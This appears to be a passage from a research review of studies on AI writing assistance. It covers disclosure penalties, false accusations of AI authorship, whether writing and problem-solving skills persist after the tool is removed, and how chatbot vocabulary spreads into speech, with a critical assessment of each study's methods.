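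Disclosure probably matters least for the persuasion results, or at least for those on factual policy arguments, because the label made so little difference there. The gains in creative writing are more vulnerable to it. AI ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, and a 6.2% penalty would cancel most of that if the two percentages are comparable. Disclosure could also reverse the small gain in trust that Röttger and colleagues found, since people who admit using AI tend to be trusted less. But the recruiters who knew which cover letters involved ChatGPT did not rate those letters lower.

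Readers may also assume AI was used when nobody has disclosed it. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to rate research abstracts. The raters could not reliably identify the AI-written ones, but their beliefs about AI use still affected their ratings. In the LinkedIn study, people who said they judged posts by whether they "sounded like AI" rated the refined posts lower. This correlation was weak (r = −0.18 for trustworthiness) and does not establish causation.

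The penalty for using AI might shrink if everyone assumed AI had helped with everything. Joos and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Suspecting AI use reduced readers' trust when they thought the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing, but not when they thought AI had written them all.

### Suspicion of writers who used no AI

The Airbnb hosts lost trust because of AI help they had never had, and the same thing now happens outside experiments. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. A language model flagged 38 reviews (4.4%) as alleging that AI had written the book, but two of them made no such claim. Of the remaining 36, seven gave no evidence, and two were about books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. One reviewer wrote that the 2019 book "read like copied from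 ChatGPT".

Some of the other accusations may be right, since several reviewers pointed to authors who did not seem to exist or pictures that looked AI-generated. But the two older books show that people also use "AI-generated" to mean dull or formulaic, and a human author cannot easily disprove the accusation.

Students can also face false suspicion. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had wrongly accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Some may not have been telling the truth, and the figure does not separate accusations by teachers from those based on detectors. In the LinkedIn study, readers attributed 22% of the human-written posts to AI, although they could have answered "don't know".

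Nobody has measured how much suspicion of AI use harms writers who did not use it. Dibia found that books accused of AI use ranked no lower on Amazon than the others in the sample. But the sample contained only bestsellers, so it excluded any books that suspicion had already pushed off the list.

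## Do writers keep or lose skill when the tool is taken away?

The professionals in Noy and Zhang's experiment got better grades with ChatGPT, but many handed in what it wrote, so the grades do not show how well they could write on their own afterwards. Experiments that later tested people without the tool have found both gains and losses in skill.

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which people who practised with AI later wrote better without it. It also reports an October 2025 survey of 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28, in which 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier and 62% that it makes them learn less.

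### Practising cover letters

In the first experiment, 2,238 people rewrote a bad cover letter and then read a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more" and "make reading easy". One group practised on a second letter with an AI tool that rewrote text according to these principles. Another practised alone, and a third did not practise. Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI.

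On an unaided test, people who had practised with AI scored 0.38 SD higher than those who had practised alone, although they had typed only about a quarter as much. A day later, 87% of participants took another unaided test, and the lead was 0.41 SD. On that second test, those who had practised alone, which took about four minutes, did no better than people who had not practised.

In another experiment, 2,003 people practised with the tool, practised alone, or read a letter rewritten by the AI. Those who only read the example improved as much as those who used the tool, and both groups beat the people who practised alone by about 0.35 SD. People seem to have learned from the tool by seeing what the five principles look like in a finished letter.

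In the remaining experiment, 2,997 people drafted a letter and revised it the next day using an AI tool, Google Search, or comments and a rewrite from one of 49 professional editors. On a new letter written without help, the AI group scored 0.20 SD higher than the group helped by editors and 0.46 SD higher than the Google group.

These scores are biased towards the tool because GPT-4o graded each letter on the same five principles that the lesson taught and the tool applied. People who had seen the tool's work had therefore seen what earned a high score. Lira and colleagues also had people compare pairs of letters and choose the applicant they would rather interview. In the first experiment, they chose letters from the AI group 54% of the time. If these judges had valued exactly what GPT-4o graded and never disagreed, a lead of 0.4 SD would have won about 61% of the comparisons. In the experiment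 with editors, letters from the AI group and the editors' group each won 51% of the time.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can learn a particular style from AI examples and still use it a day later, but much weaker evidence that AI teaches writing better than an editor does.

### Essays a week later

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested a harder kind of writing after a longer delay. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. A random half could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account (GPT-4o) open. About 70% of them used it. All the students then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a new essay on the same topic, again without AI.

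Access to AI raised scores by 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) on the first test and by 3.9 points (0.21 SD) on the second, a week later. So 54% of the gain remained when measured in points, but 75% when measured in SDs. The percentages differ because scores varied less on the second test, probably because it had ten questions instead of five and luck mattered less. In a July 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes had reported gains of 6.7 and 5.1 points, which would mean about 76% remained. The study had too few students to show which figure is closer to the truth.

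Cheating may also have inflated the first gain. Students with access to AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first test, for instance by looking things up. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of the gain. If cheating did inflate the gain, students retained a larger share of their real learning a week later than the raw scores suggest.

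Graders who did not know which students had used AI also rated the AI group's unaided second essays 0.24 SD higher in overall quality. With about 100 students in each group, chance could produce a difference nearly that large. In the July version, the gain in overall quality was not statistically significant, though the gains in style and in relevance to the question were.

The essays did not become more alike, even while students had access to AI. The average cosine similarity between essays on the same question was 0.774 without AI, and access changed it by only 0.001. Students mostly used ChatGPT to explain concepts, so they may have taken fewer ideas from it for their essays than Doshi and Hauser's writers did for their stories.

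How students used ChatGPT seems to have mattered. In the July analysis, students who had ChatGPT do the work for them (automation users) wrote first essays 0.54 SD better than students without AI, but their lead was only 0.02 SD on the second essay a week later. Students who worked with ChatGPT (augmentation users) gained little on the first essay but were 0.22 SD ahead on the second, although that lead could be due to chance.

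This contrast rests on very few people. The July version classed 32% of AI users as automation users, but the October version classed 9%, or roughly seven students, and put many more in a mixed group. Students also chose how to use ChatGPT, and those who had it write their essay may already have been less interested in the topic.

The experiment also held study time almost constant, at about 33 minutes in both groups, though students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, students can use AI to finish sooner and do something else. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results, mainly among students who seemed to have let it do their homework.

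### Small gains, or none

In the Argentine experiment on education and AI, participants answered three questions about the business problem immediately after losing access to the assistant. Cruces and colleagues found that less educated participants who had used it scored 0.17 SD higher than those who had not. More educated participants gained 0.07 SD, which could be due to chance. Both gains were less than a seventh of the same groups' gains while they had the assistant.

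The questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, so they could do well by remembering the assistant's answer. Cruces and colleagues therefore call the gain "carry-over" rather than learning. Among people who had asked the assistant for a lot of help, those who spent longer than average on the task later scored 0.67 SD higher than those who spent less, though the two groups had done equally well while they had the assistant. Those who spent longer may simply have been more conscientious, but the result fits the idea that people learn little from a good answer unless they study it.

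Writing about a new topic is a stricter test of whether students keep what they learned from AI feedback. The Hechinger Report describes an experiment by Jennifer Meyer in which 200 German high-school students received AI feedback on a draft of an English essay, while 250 others revised without feedback. The feedback improved the revised essays, but when the students wrote about a different topic, the feedback group did no better than the others. One round of feedback may be too little to change how someone writes.

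The kind of assistant may matter less than the writer's experience. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) compared a reactive assistant with a proactive one and found no significant difference in how well students wrote immediately after losing access to the assistant. According to Contractor and Reyes, David Autor and colleagues found that a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones.

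### Fractions and giving up

The strongest evidence of harm comes from arithmetic. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, some participants could use GPT-5 while they worked. The researchers had given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems without it.

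In the first experiment, people who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while people who never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. But this comparison was unfair to the AI group, because the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than three of the first 12 problems right. That removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group, whose weaker members could get the answers from GPT-5.

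The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The AI group solved 71% of the problems and the control group 77%, a smaller gap (0.20 SD) but still larger than chance would easily explain. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. At least for fractions, the evidence that people solve fewer problems is stronger than the evidence that they give up sooner. Grace Liu and colleagues report that the AI group both performed worse and gave up more in the reading experiment.

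In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had performed similarly beforehand, but people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task. They had little reason to care because their pay did not depend on correct answers.

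The control group also practised 11 problems and saw the correct solution after each mistake. People who asked for answers missed most of that practice. The test came immediately afterwards, so part of the drop may reflect irritation at losing the assistant, which could pass within minutes. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) argues more generally that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

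### Five days of ideas with ChatGPT

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 Chinese students for longer, testing them daily for a week and again a month later. Each day that week, the students listed creative uses for an everyday object and proposed a solution to a practical problem, such as finding new functions for virtual-reality glasses. On days two to six, 31 of them could use ChatGPT. Nobody could use it on the first or last day, or in the follow-up, when the students listed uses for a sponge.

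The ChatGPT group did much better while it had the tool. Qinghan Liu and colleagues conclude that its creativity then returned to baseline, because nearly all the differences on the seventh day and after a month were not statistically significant. The two exceptions in their tables both favoured the ChatGPT group, which gave more useful solutions on day 7 and more novel uses for the sponge after a month. With dozens of comparisons, two significant results could easily arise by chance.

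The study was also too small to rule out a modest lasting gain. With about 30 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was roughly 0.7 SD or more. On day 7, the ChatGPT group's solutions scored about 0.39 SD higher for the quality of their writing, structure and logic. This is almost exactly the gain that Lira and colleagues found, but it was not significant in such a small sample. The data show no sign that five days with ChatGPT made people less creative, but they don't settle whether it helped.

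The ChatGPT group's ideas remained more alike than the control group's. A month later, the average similarity of the sponge ideas was 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the control group, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 on the first day. This is the main evidence that homogenisation outlasts access to the tool, but it comes from one three-minute exercise, and Contractor and Reyes found no increase in similarity among essays.

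### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

The best-known study of this question has the weakest evidence about writing skill. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with an LLM, a search engine or no tool while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity. Each person stayed in the same group for three sessions. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the LLM wrote without it and those who had used no tool wrote with the LLM.

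In a study by Kosmyna and colleagues, the group that wrote essays with an LLM showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. People who moved from the LLM to writing alone did not fully catch up. The researchers concluded that prolonged use may impair thinking and learning, an effect they call "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study with this design would need about 159 people. Some comparisons between essay topics involved only two to four essays per group. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* also gives contradictory accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session, and does not clearly explain how the researchers corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data.

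The fourth session tests persistence, but it had no group that kept its old tool. Participants also wrote on topics they had already written about, so any change could come from familiarity with the topic rather than from switching tools. Stanković and colleagues add that weaker connectivity could reflect a shift of attention or lower motivation.

People find it harder to quote sentences they did not compose, so poor recall shows that they did less of the writing but not that they have become worse at it. The group with a search engine quoted its own writing as well as the group with no tool did, so outside help did not in itself impair recall.

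### Why do the results differ?

| Study | Comparison group | Instruction | Unaided test | Main use of AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira and colleagues, first experiment | Practised alone | Lesson on five principles | New cover letter, minutes and one day later | Edited its rewrite | +0.38 SD, then +0.41 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Same study time, no AI | Introductory reading | New essay on the same topic, a week later | Explanations | +0.24 SD |
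| Cruces and colleagues | Same task alone | None on the problem | Questions on the same problem, at once | Full or partial drafts | +0.17 SD (less educated), +0.07 SD (more educated) |
| Meyer | Revised without feedback | Comments on a draft | Essay on a new topic | Feedback | No gain |
| Grace Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Same problems alone | Solutions after mistakes | Three new fractions, at once | Answers | −0.20 SD |
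| Qinghan Liu and colleagues | Same tasks alone | None | New ideas, one day and a month later | Ideas and solutions | No clear difference in quality |

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the split. A reader can see the qualities that make a finished cover letter good and copy them, but the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show how to solve the next one. Lira and colleagues make this point and doubt that their results extend to mathematics or programming.

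AI is also more likely to look harmful when the comparison group gets useful practice. People who practised cover letters alone learned almost nothing, so AI users needed to learn only a little to do better, whereas those who practised fractions alone saw a worked solution after every mistake, which is a good way to learn.

Instruction may help people benefit from AI text. In the cover-letter study, people had a lesson on what to look for before they saw any AI writing, and the Middlebury students knew they would be tested. The people solving fractions had no lesson and no reason to remember the answers. Nobody has yet varied the instruction while keeping the task and the tool the same, so this explanation is untested.

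The delay before testing does not by itself explain why some studies find gains and others find losses. Studies that tested people immediately after removing the tool found both, and the gains in cover letters were as large a day later. Grace Liu and colleagues cite a study by Barcaui in which undergraduates still performed worse some time after AI-assisted coursework. Liu and colleagues' own fraction experiments tested people only immediately, so they cannot show whether the drop in performance they found lasts.

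In most of these studies, people who let the model do the work learned less, but they chose to work that way, so the evidence is only suggestive. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning the tool in a school experiment. According to Contractor and Reyes, students who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 later scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that a version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm.

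*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people solving logic puzzles asked for more help when it cost them less. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and those who had done more of the reasoning themselves improved more. People's results with help poorly predicted what they could do alone, which is a problem for teachers who judge students by assisted work.

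Yet effort is not always necessary. People who only read an AI-written cover letter, without practising, later wrote better letters than those who practised alone, despite spending less than half as long. For a skill as simple as applying five principles of style, a clear example may teach more than several minutes of unguided effort. Building an argument or deciding what to say may need far more practice, but the cover-letter task tested neither.

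### Words picked up from chatbots

People may also pick up a model's language habits without trying to. Words that LLMs use unusually often have become more common in print, but much of that increase could come from people pasting in chatbot text. Unscripted speech largely rules out this explanation, because speakers aren't reading from a text.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022, with equal numbers of episodes from each podcast. Use of 20 words associated with LLMs rose by about 23% on average. Use of their synonyms rose by only 3%, which could be due to chance, so a change in topics is an unlikely explanation. But six of the 20 words, including "crucial" and "realm", became less common, and a comparison of two periods cannot show whether the others were already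 rising before ChatGPT.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) address that problem in a much larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They used 824,634 podcast episodes and trained a program to keep only those that sounded spontaneous. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they combined other words whose popularity had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. They used this combination, called a synthetic control, to estimate how common the word would have been without ChatGPT.

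In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval: 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates as the supposed release date, so it is unlikely that ChatGPT merely picked up words that were already spreading.

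Podcasts cannot show whether speakers got the words from a chatbot, from AI-written articles or from one another. Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

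People also copy the words of human conversation partners, to a similar degree, so the effect may not be specific to chatbots. The experiment covered only a few minutes, and the podcast data suggest that the habit can reverse. By early 2026, "delve" had fallen 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts. Speakers may have begun to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI, and newer models use it less. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common.

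Researchers have much less evidence about unaided writing because they usually cannot tell whether a text is unaided. The second essays at Middlebury are an exception, since students wrote them under supervision. An AI detector flagged no more text from students who had used AI a week earlier than from those who had not. But half an hour with ChatGPT may be too little to change someone's style, and a detector could miss a few borrowed words.

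### The longest follow-up

Among these experiments, the Middlebury one has the longest controlled follow-up of unaided writing, an average of 6.99 days after a single session. The month-long follow-up by Qinghan Liu and colleagues tested lists of ideas, not prose. In *When Scaffolding Breaks* (2025), school pupils learning English wrote with AI and then, two to three weeks later, wrote an unaided essay on the same topic, but we cannot tell from their scores alone what the AI had taught them.

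Testing people a week after one session is also a poor way to learn how daily AI use affects experienced writers. These writers already have the skill and could lose it through lack of practice, whereas most of these experiments tested whether people learned something new. Some doctors may have lost skill in this way. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study of several colonoscopy centres in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards, though other things may have changed over the same period.

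The only evidence on professional writers is self-reported. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, surveyed 403 of them. Those who saw AI as a rival reported doing more to maintain their skills, while those who saw it as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction. Writers who held both views reported high productivity and said they also kept up their skills. The study surveyed writers only once and did not test their writing, so it cannot show whether any of them had become worse at writing.
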